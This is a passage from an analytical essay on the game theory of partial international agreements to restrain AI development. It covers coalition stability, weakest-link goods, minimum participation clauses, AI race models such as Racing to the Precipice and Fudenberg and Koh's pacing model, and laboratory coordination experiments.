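| 7.5 | 8 | 25 | 20 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When states give up little by holding back, their restraint produces a large gain for the world, but a handful of states can already profit from an agreement, and nothing forces the rest to join. When they give up a lot, no state profits until every state joins, and the profit is tiny. In the extreme case in Barrett's 1998 paper, holding back costs a country 149 and gives each of the 150 countries a benefit of 1. A treaty among all 150 can be sustained, and each country's net gain is 1.

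He thought protecting the ozone layer fitted the pattern. Banning the chemicals that destroy ozone was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if the others did not, so cooperation among those countries added little. It was harder to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to them.

Repeated dealings still leave the limit at three states in Barrett's analysis. A threat to race forever if anyone races once can hold any number of patient states together, as long as they believe it. Barrett doubted that they would, because once the offender was ready to return, everyone would do better to forgive it. He therefore allowed only punishments that the punishers would want to carry out, and settled on one in which the offender makes amends by holding back while the others race. In the ten-state example, each of the nine punishers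 would get 1 from the offender's restraint but 7.5 by forgiving it at once, so the threat is not credible. It is credible with three states, where full cooperation is worth only 0.5 to each, but not with four.

Economists have replied to Barrett mostly by changing the model. Osmani and Tol observe that the basic model can't explain a treaty with as many members as the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone agreement. One change they describe lets states form several coalitions at once. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* starts from a version of the basic model in which no more than three countries sign, provided that none can cut its emissions to zero or below. When the countries also trade fuel and goods, and the members move first, the stable agreement may be much larger. According to the paper, this would be good news only if larger agreements also cut emissions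 more.

Caparrós and Finus draw a distinction that explains much of the disagreement. In some problems, such as cutting pollution, outsiders gain when a coalition grows, and coalitions tend to stay small. In others outsiders lose when it grows, as when members of a trade agreement put tariffs on outsiders' goods, and most models then predict that everyone joins. Barrett himself credited the Montreal Protocol's success in deterring free riders to its threat of trade sanctions against outsiders. An AI agreement that offers only restraint is of the first kind, and positional advantage strengthens the incentive to stay out, because each new member both lowers the risk to holdouts and increases their advantage over members.

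In Barrett's game, large coalitions achieve little because they form only when the cost is high or the benefit is low, and both shrink the total gain. Positional advantage weakens this link. When holdouts take something from members, a large coalition is necessary even though the total gain is no smaller. A large number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an AI agreement achieves either much or little, unless one also knows why so many had to sign.

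### Weakest links and paying the reluctant

These calculations all assume summation, and the incentives are quite different under the weakest link. If all states are alike, they already want the same level of safety, and Caparrós and Finus find that an agreement adds nothing. Their result assumes that the states don't get stuck at a lower level than they all want.

When states value safety differently, they can gain more from an agreement, but it is harder to reach. Suppose that two states share a safety level *Q*, which costs each of them *Q*²/2. A cautious state values each unit of safety at 6 and a reluctant one at 2, so separately they would choose levels of 6 and 2. The shared level is the lower of the two, 2, which is worth 10 to the cautious state and 2 to the reluctant one. Their combined payoff is highest at a level of 4, where the cautious state gets 16 and the reluctant one gets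 nothing. The reluctant state won't agree to that, because it already has the level it likes best. Caparrós and Finus find that, without payments between states, no agreement that raises the level above what states would choose separately is stable, because it has to include the most reluctant state, which is always better off outside.

Payments change this. If the cautious state pays the other 4, they end up with 12 and 4, and both are better off than before. Caparrós and Finus prove that when states differ, and members make suitable payments to each other, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the level. Whether such an agreement can include every state depends on how they differ. An earlier draft, *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, finds that the best mix is a set of similar, fairly reluctant states and one very cautious state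 that compensates them. The worst mix has one state far more reluctant than the rest.

Two groups of four states show the difference. Each state has the same cost as before, and its preferred level equals the value it puts on a unit of safety.

| Preferred levels | Level without an agreement | Gain if all four agree | Stable with payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 7 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 18 | No |

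To hold together, an agreement has to give each state at least what it could get by leaving. In the first group these amounts total 30, and the agreement yields 32. In the second group the agreement also yields 32, but the amounts total about 35, because each cautious state would rather leave the other two to pay the reluctant one. Caparrós and Finus conclude that Barrett's paradox also holds for weakest links, since cooperation gains little in the mixes of states that favor stability.

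The paradox is weaker if not everyone has to join. In the second group, a single cautious state can pay the reluctant one to raise its level from 1 to 3. The other two cautious states match that level without paying, and the world gains 16 of the possible 18. The payer would prefer that they share the cost. An AI agreement facing one careless developer might work similarly, with a rich member paying for the developer's safety work while others benefit for free. The method breaks down if the holdout is a free driver, because it may demand more than members are willing to pay.

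Best-shot goods work like Schelling's lighthouse. If a method for controlling AI costs 2.5 to develop and is worth 1 to each of ten states, three states can pay 0.83 each and come out ahead. This coalition is no larger than the one in the first example, but it secures the entire possible gain because the method has to be invented only once. If one state values the method at more than 2.5, *k* is 1 and no agreement is needed.

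### Clauses that wait for enough members

A *minimum participation clause* keeps an agreement from binding anyone until a stated number or set of parties has joined. Nearly all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), which tests such clauses in the laboratory. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) attributes the clauses' popularity to uncertainty, since governments often don't know whether others are willing to cooperate.

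The minimum-participation clause is especially important when there is positional advantage. When *a* is 1, a state that held back before six others had joined would be worse off. If the clause is set at seven, a state can ratify first and carry on as before until the seventh joins, so it risks nothing by ratifying early. A clause set at five would be worse than none, because it would bind five states that would each lose 2.5.

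A threshold clause might also make an agreement larger than the one that would last without it. Without positional advantage or a clause, only three states stay in. If the threshold is ten, each state gets 7.5 by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins, and the world gets the whole 75. But if one state refuses, the other nine would still gain 6.5 each by going ahead without it. A state that expects them to rewrite the clause will refuse and collect 9. Positional advantage makes the threat to call off the agreement more credible. When *a* is 7, nine states would lose by going ahead, so the refuser has no reason to expect them to.

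Barrett suspected that most real minimum participation clauses don't deter free riders. Most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum, which suggests that the clause mainly helps states coordinate. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why states that know they will be tempted to free ride would accept such a clause. In their model, states choose the threshold before deciding whether to join. The ten-state example suggests one reason is that a state planning to stay out still gains from every member that joins, so it doesn't object to a high threshold for the others.

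Clauses that keep an agreement from taking effect until enough states ratify it can backfire. Hovi and Sprinz point out that a state has a veto in practice only if the agreement can't take effect without it, and that even a superpower may not be in that position. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out, the others could still reach the threshold, but only with Russia, which gained a good deal of bargaining power. The treaty took effect in 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it. During a similar wait for an AI agreement, no state would have to hold back, and one that wanted time to build AI could promise to ratify and then stall.

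A clause that requires the United States and China to join would let either one stop an AI agreement from taking effect. A clause that only counts signatures could bring the agreement into force without either country, leaving its members exposed to competition from both. A threshold based on the share of the world's advanced computing power would better measure whether members are protected, but anyone with a large enough share could still block the agreement. Most such clauses apply only when a treaty starts. For the threat of collapse to keep members in, the treaty would have to lapse if membership fell back below the threshold.

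### When states care about the gap itself

In the positional example, members lose something concrete to holdouts. Some scholars of international relations make the different claim that states care about their lead over a rival for its own sake and turn down deals that would help the rival more. The political scientist Duncan Snidal tested this claim in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) and found that such a concern obstructs cooperation between two states, but that this effect weakens quickly as the number of states grows.

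In the two-state assurance game from the first section, mutual restraint gives each side 4, while racing against a restrained rival gives the racer 3 and the rival 0. Suppose each side subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. Once that fraction passes one quarter, mutual restraint is worth less than 3, so racing against a restrained rival becomes the better choice and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If each side subtracts its rival's whole payoff, mutual restraint is worth no more than mutual racing.

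Suppose that ten states each compare themselves with the average of the other nine, and that two of them make a deal worth 1 to each. Even a state that cares only about its lead over that average gains 0.89 from the deal, because its partner's gain raises the average by only one ninth. A state that refuses such deals falls behind those that accept them.

This reasoning fits trade deals better than it fits restraint on AI. The gains from a trade deal go mostly to its members, but the safety from restraint goes to everyone, so restraint never improves a member's position relative to other states. If seven of ten states join an agreement, with *c* at 2.5 and no positional advantage, each member ends up 2.5 behind every holdout and 0.83 behind the average of the other nine states. As Snidal's argument suggests, having many members can narrow the gap with the average, but this helps only a state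 that worries about the average. If the United States compares itself only with China, or China only with the United States, joining leaves it 2.5 behind when the rival stays out and level when the rival joins, however many other states have signed.

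## Game-theory models of AI races

In the coalition models of the previous section, a holdout takes a fixed amount from each member. Economists who model AI races instead let each developer choose how fast to go and how careful to be, knowing that its rivals are choosing too. Most of these models have two players, so they are simplest to apply to a partial agreement by treating the members as one player and the holdout as the other. The members then want to know when a player does better by holding back, even though its rival may not hold back.

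### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the *enmity* between the teams, so a team gets 0.2 from it if enmity is 0.8.

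When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives this result as a limiting case of its own model. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% risk of disaster. A lead of 0.6 reduces the risk to 25%, and a lead of 0.8 removes it. The leader gives up just enough safety that the laggard would gain nothing by sacrificing more safety to overtake it. In this model, the members of an agreement can be careful in proportion to their lead over the holdout.

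Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the assumption that the best performer always wins with a model in which better performance only raises the odds of winning. A parameter called *decisiveness* sets how much. A state that is ahead by 0.1 in performance wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and more than 99% of the time at 50. Risk mostly rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners on safety helps a state only if it is likely to change who wins.

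They also vary what states know about each other's capabilities. If capabilities are public, two states that are far apart compete less, but two that are close cut safety drastically. If each state knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take large risks because they fear they are behind. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

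The paper's example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. But by the paper's figures, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance of the gap can't explain most of the buildup.

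The result about openness matters for inspections because they reveal how capable each side is. But states in this model choose their safety levels once and can't respond to what they learn later, so openness can't help them keep a bargain. Emery-Xu and colleagues say information may play a different role when agreements are possible.

Safety also falls if the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In the simplest version, where states don't know even their own capability, an enmity of 0.9 and equal responsibility for the risk reduce each state's chosen safety level by 45%.

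### When the loosest rules decide the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) combines the weakest-link rule with a contest. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger against competitors, but beyond some unknown level of looseness it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest developer's choice affects whether that happens, so a developer that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up strength without making anybody safer, and it does better to loosen its restrictions to match. In equilibrium all the developers choose the same level, and the one that most wants to win determines which levels can last.

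On Hirshleifer's island, nobody profits from having a lower dyke than the neighbors. Polborn's developers do, so their shared interest in survival may not restrain them much. When the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ))

Here N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning as a fraction of the loss from catastrophe, and α sets how strongly looser rules improve the odds of winning. In the table, π is 0.1, so for every developer a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a win is good.

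| Developers | Catastrophe risk if α is 3 | Catastrophe risk if α is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

These are the best cases. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too.

Surprisingly, the risk is higher with two developers than with ten. A catastrophe is equally bad for a developer however many others die with it, but with more competitors, loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins. The table implies that if four of five rivals merged into a bloc facing one holdout, the risk could rise from 32% to 42%, though this reading seems too literal because the bloc might value winning less than its most reckless member did. Still, the table suggests that a coalition that races the holdout as a single competitor may be more dangerous than the separate rivals it replaced.

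Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same industry-wide pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Polborn's earlier model has no such pool because loosening restrictions uses up no resources.

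The later paper identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, while in smaller markets they can expect to gain from achieving it. Presumably each firm in a larger market would still rather reach AGI itself than leave it to a rival, since a rival's AGI could expose it to the danger without the profit. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. A cap on members' computing power could therefore make their own systems safer or less safe, depending on the market's size. The paper also finds that mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

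### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's safety matters. In one situation in their model, a careful leader knowingly lets a reckless laggard race on. Which situation two states are in depends on the *capability gap* between them and on the harm from a catastrophe, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The model's formulas give the ranges below for a winner-takes-all race with low technological uncertainty. The first column shows the gap as the leader's chance of winning when both states race or both pause.

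| Leader's chance | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

The four situations are Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony, in the order of the columns. Trust is an assurance game, so either mutual cooperation or mutual defection can last. Subversion appears once the leader's chance passes about 79%.

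In the 88% row with a catastrophe cost of 2, if the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62% and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to less than 6%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, so it pauses. The laggard's is 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races. The leader's pause removes more than 60% of the risk, whereas a one-sided pause between equal states removes less than a fifth. If the leader's chance of winning starts at 95%, its pause cuts the risk to under 3%. On these assumptions, an agreement that leaves out only a distant laggard achieves most of the risk reduction of a complete one.

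Smaller stakes and greater technological uncertainty both make restraint easier. With no gap, if the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3 of the winner's prize, the thresholds drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If technological uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then changes the odds of winning less.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for human extinction is often about 5%, but at least 38% of respondents put the chance of a disaster on that scale at 10% or more. In their formulas, the same parameter sets both the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains, so raising the assumed risk to 30% also makes racing faster. Between equal states, the threshold for pausing together then falls from 1.6 to 0.6, but the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to 21. A more dangerous race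 thus makes a lone pause harder to justify, which wouldn't be the case if the danger came from the technology itself and not from haste.

A pause is also milder in this model than in most proposals, because a pausing state still has some chance of winning. Its policy resembles careful development more than a halt. In the model, the race ends once somebody wins, although the paper acknowledges that a loser might go on to build its own system.

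### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that continually respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, and the level it has reached is the safety line. There is no risk while the leader's capability is at or below the line. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate that depends on how far the leader is above the line. The follower's position does not affect the risk. Pacing means moving along the line at speed *g*.

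In the simplest case, the disaster rate above the line is a constant λ. When the rate rises with distance from the line, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an equivalent constant rate. As in the first section, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

| Disaster rate | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
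| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

Suppose we measure time in years, α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and safety research moves at half of racing speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year. That is worth the danger to both if λ is below 0.1, or about a 10% chance of disaster a year. But if its rival is racing anyway, a firm adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 a year to its own growth by racing too. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing as long as λ is below 0.25, or about a 22% chance of disaster a year.

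Between those cutoff rates, both firms would rather pace but can get stuck in a race, as in an assurance game. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so positional advantage creates this trap. Faster safety research narrows the gap and lowers both cutoffs. If *g* is 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.02 and 0.05, and firms can sustain pacing at much lower levels of danger.

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader on the safety line stays there while the follower races to catch up, and then both pace. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that instead expects the race to resume earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit by waiting and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races, even though the gain is only 1.5%. A holdout that races to close a gap therefore doesn't necessarily defeat a pause, because the outcome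 depends on what it does after catching up.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader does better to pace for a while, even against a rival that will always race. Its own system is still the best in the world, so holding it on the safety line keeps everyone safe. This lasts only until the rival overtakes it, after which the leader's restraint no longer affects the risk. A leader whose system is already above the line does not always wait for safety research to catch up. If the research is too far behind, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so the leader races forever.

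### Hidden progress and doubts about the rival

All of that assumes each firm can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new systems stay secret for some time before release. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unseen during that time and keep its lead after its rival reacts. Their formula gives the longest period of secrecy that pacing can survive. The table uses the same numbers as before and assumes firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

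| Disaster rate a year | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | none |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | any length |

Secrecy is most harmful when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their unreleased systems. In this version of the model, though, an unreleased system poses no risk. If such a system could escape the laboratory that built it, hidden racing would endanger everyone before anyone could react.

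*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can't restart once they have stopped. In this model, existing systems are safe and only developing the technology further is dangerous. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival stood still forever. In one example, a firm without a serious rival would stop when the disaster rate reached about 0.43, but two competing firms can still continue until it reaches 0.8.

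If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the race may have no natural end. A firm that stops alone falls behind and still bears the risk from its rival's continued racing, so both may race until disaster. Firms may also doubt that their rivals are sensible. If each thinks its rival is fairly likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race forever, and with high trust, two sensible firms very rarely race forever.

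A committed holdout resembles the player type that never stops, so the members' beliefs about it matter as much as its intentions. Better monitoring doesn't always help. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, which eliminates the equilibrium where both stop at once. Only much faster detection restores it. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a different danger, which comes from firms learning that the race is close.

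### What an agreement has to withstand

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two rival blocs that already have an agreement would keep it. The guarantees in the title are a proposed technology in which a secure processor on an AI chip could prove how the chip has been used, or refuse to run forbidden computations. The value of keeping the agreement is 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If one bloc breaks the agreement, the other responds by racing. The agreement is stable if

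(value of winning) × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (first defector's chance of winning) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56%. The model assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which makes the agreement look more stable than it is, as the paper acknowledges. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% limit would fall to 68%.

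The same condition applies to joining, except that one bloc may start well ahead. A leader that has an 80% chance of winning and values winning at 1.5 would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17%. If it put the risk lower, the other bloc might offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

The best design therefore gives the first defector the smallest gain. Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported what they had done than if they enforced the rules. If one side finds a way around enforcement, its rival's chips stay locked, and the rival may need a long time to free them. Under an agreement that relies only on verification, the rival can respond as soon as it detects a violation. The exception is if even a few hours of rule-breaking could be decisive, which Aarne and Petrie consider unlikely at present.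 The drawback of unrestricted chips is that both sides can turn all of them to forbidden work at once if the agreement collapses.

The first defector's gain may also grow while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower learns partly from its own research and partly from the leader's discoveries, which supply 81% of its progress at the start. If the leader pauses alone, the follower has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. The leader's pause can therefore last longer than its lead, whereas the two were equal in the first section's example. But a slowdown by the leader alone can raise the world's total risk even while lowering the leader's own. If the slowdown comes late, the follower can catch up when both systems are already very capable.

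If both sides pause, each has to watch for secret work by the other. The leader has roughly as long to respond as the follower would need to reach the frozen frontier. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would go faster every month. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, and the leader's response time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Shorter response times require more monitoring, and at some point the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating.

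| Conditions | Months until the agreement can no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Both sides do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 0 |

*Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. Gan chose most of these numbers to illustrate the model or took them from the project's scenario, so the dates are not forecasts. The numbers also leave out the military secrets that inspections might expose. The model's mechanism is more reliable than its dates, and it suggests that a pause should limit the growth of computing power as well as its use. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

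### Fines that deter cheating and joining

Aarne and Petrie treat the end of the agreement as the only punishment. An agreement among companies could also impose fines, but the members would have to consider how the fines affect both participation and compliance. Suppose that membership is worth 10 to a developer and that following the rules reduces that value by 4. A developer that secretly breaks the rules avoids that loss and gains another 6. Inspectors catch half of all cheats, but they also wrongly punish 5% of honest members.

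A member that cheats gains 10 but raises its chance of being fined by 45 percentage points, so a fine deters cheating only if it is above about 22. An honest member gains 6 from joining, before fines, and has a 5% chance of being fined by mistake, so it stays outside the agreement if the fine is above 120. A fine between about 22 and 120 therefore deters cheating without keeping honest members out.

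Worse inspections narrow this range of workable fines from both ends. If inspectors catch only 15% of cheats and wrongly punish 10% of honest members, the fine has to be above 200 to deter cheating and below 60 to attract members, so no fine works. Holdouts can also leave no workable fine. If membership is worth only 5 because many developers stay out, honest members accept a fine of at most 20, which is too small to deter cheating. Barrett argues that a punishment strong enough to keep members in will also stop them from cheating, but his argument leaves out mistaken punishments. Better detection is the safer remedy because it discourages cheating without driving honest developers away.

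### Two players and no club

A model that treats the members as one player cannot represent a member leaving, the problem discussed in the previous section. A strictly two-player model has no partial agreement in the usual sense, because a pause by one side is unilateral and a pause by both is full participation. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a moratorium, whereas Polborn's results suggest that more rivals could reduce recklessness.

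Some models allow more than two players. Polborn allows any number of developers, but each acts alone. In *Racing to Ruin*, the race eventually ends if firms can see each other stop, and this result extends to any number of firms because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) has any number of racers, who can make deals to share intellectual property and work together. Having fewer racers makes it easier to find partners and notice violations, although negotiating and verifying each deal still takes resources.

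None of these models includes a club, whose members share a benefit such as chips or market access and deny it to the holdout. Gan's model comes closest, because its leader can delay the follower catching up by slowing the follower's research or the spread of the leader's own ideas. But slowing a holdout is different from giving it a reason to join. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a benefit that depended on pacing would work like a higher α for firms that pace, and could make pacing the best choice at disaster rates where only racing would otherwise last.

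## Laboratory experiments on incomplete groups

Economists have had volunteers play simplified versions of many of these games and paid them according to how well they did. An experimenter can change one feature at a time, such as the size of the group, which nobody can do with governments. But most of the players are students, and they usually take home less than forty dollars.

### Weakest links and the size of the group

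The best-known experiment on the weakest link comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everybody chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everybody chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if somebody else chose 1.

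*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes experiments in which undergraduates in Texas could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session.

| Players | Result |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 72% at the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same groups, when effort cost nothing | 96% at the highest effort by the fifth round |
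| The same groups, when effort cost 10 cents again | 84% at the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs who stayed together | 90% at the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs who changed partners every round | No clear trend |

Choices in the large groups fell even though nobody gained from it. The second row suggests that the players understood the game and that doubt about each other held them back. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then the better bet only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. With one partner, that partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. With 15 others acting independently, each has to be more than 95% likely to do so. In a group of five, like the five AI powers, each of the other four has to be more than 84% likely to do so.

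Di Girolamo (2015) had groups of three and six play a similar game for ten rounds and found that the groups of three coordinated more easily. Gillet and Van Vugt similarly found that coordination problems began with more than three players. If the danger from AI depends on the least careful developer, a pact between the United States and China alone may therefore be much easier to sustain than one among five powers, provided that no third power can build the dangerous system.

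The order of moves also matters. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared weakest-link, best-shot and summation games. When players moved one after another, the results strongly matched the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot. When everyone chose at once, they found only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal. This fits Varian's argument that a visible first move helps in a weakest-link problem. But their weakest-link games had only two players, so the results don't show whether a first move would help a larger group.

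### Shutting out low contributors

Players in those experiments could not change their groups. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) tested what happened when some players could choose their partners. Groups of 8 or 24 played 30 rounds with the same payoffs as before, in points worth half a euro cent each. In the version with a choice, two players interacted only if both wanted to. A player's earnings depended on the lowest effort among their partners, and shrank in proportion if the player interacted with only part of the group.

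| | Average effort | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 players, no choice of partners | 4.00 | 61% |
| 8 players, free choice | 6.85 | 88% |
| 24 players, no choice of partners | 1.78 | 48% |
| 24 players, free choice | 6.83 | 78% |

The paper's theoretical benchmark predicted that everybody would sink to the lowest effort in both versions. Instead, high-effort players cut off those who made less effort. In the groups of eight, a player who matched or exceeded a partner's effort lost that partner less than 1% of the time. A player who made the lowest effort among a partner's contacts lost that partner 38.5% of the time, and 72% of the players shut out in this way raised their effort. Cutting somebody off cost the excluder money in that round in slightly more than half of the cases, but within about ten rounds hardly anybody was left to exclude. *Free neighborhood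 choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* reports a similar benefit in assurance games.

One group of 24 continued to cooperate even though a single player kept dropping to lower efforts. Some of the others eventually refused to deal with that player at all. The holdout received an average of 5 of 23 possible offers per round, while everyone else averaged 21.

Exclusion in this game does more than a club can, which weakens the support these results seem to give clubs. It reduces the low contributor's earnings and also stops their low effort from reducing everyone else's. Suppose seven players choose 7 and the eighth chooses 1. The seven earn 10 points each if they keep the eighth and 111 if they exclude the eighth. If the eighth's low effort still counted after exclusion, as a holdout's escaped superintelligence would, they would earn about 9 each and would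 have no reason to keep up their own effort unless the holdout gave in. AI powers can withhold chips from a holdout, but they can't shut out the effects of a superintelligence that escapes from it. Exclusion might protect them better against stolen or published models, because vaccines and computer security can limit the harm.

Another way to build a large group is to start with a small one and add players slowly, as Roberto Weber did in a 2006 experiment that Riedl and colleagues describe. Groups of up to nine players reliably stayed above the lowest effort level but rarely reached the highest.

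### Thresholds, known and unknown

If a catastrophe happens only when total effort falls short of a threshold, some players can make up for others who contribute less. Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a group of six €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held less than the target of €120 at the end, the players lost whatever they had left with a probability they knew in advance. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

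Expected payoffs explain much of this. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps on average €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at a 50% risk and €36 at a 10% risk, so paying makes sense only when the risk is high.

At a 90% risk, the group could still gain by meeting its target with one or two holdouts. If one player pays nothing, the other five can pay €24 each and keep €16. If two pay nothing, the other four can pay €30 each and keep €10, which is still better than the €4 they could expect if they paid nothing and the group missed its target. If three pay nothing, the other three have to pay all €40. In Schelling's terms, *k* is four out of six. But each holdout keeps €40, so everybody would like to be one of the two.

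Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would succeed if uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail if it was large. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design and results in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each player in a group of ten proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge, and the group then played a single round. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05, but each player lost €15 if the group's total fell below the threshold.

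An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return, so it is worth buying only if it lowers the expected loss by more than 95 cents.

| Where the threshold could lie | What one more chip saves its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if the group is one chip short | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | About €1.40 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | About €0.70 | 0% |
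| 135 to 165 | About €0.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | About €0.15 | 0% |

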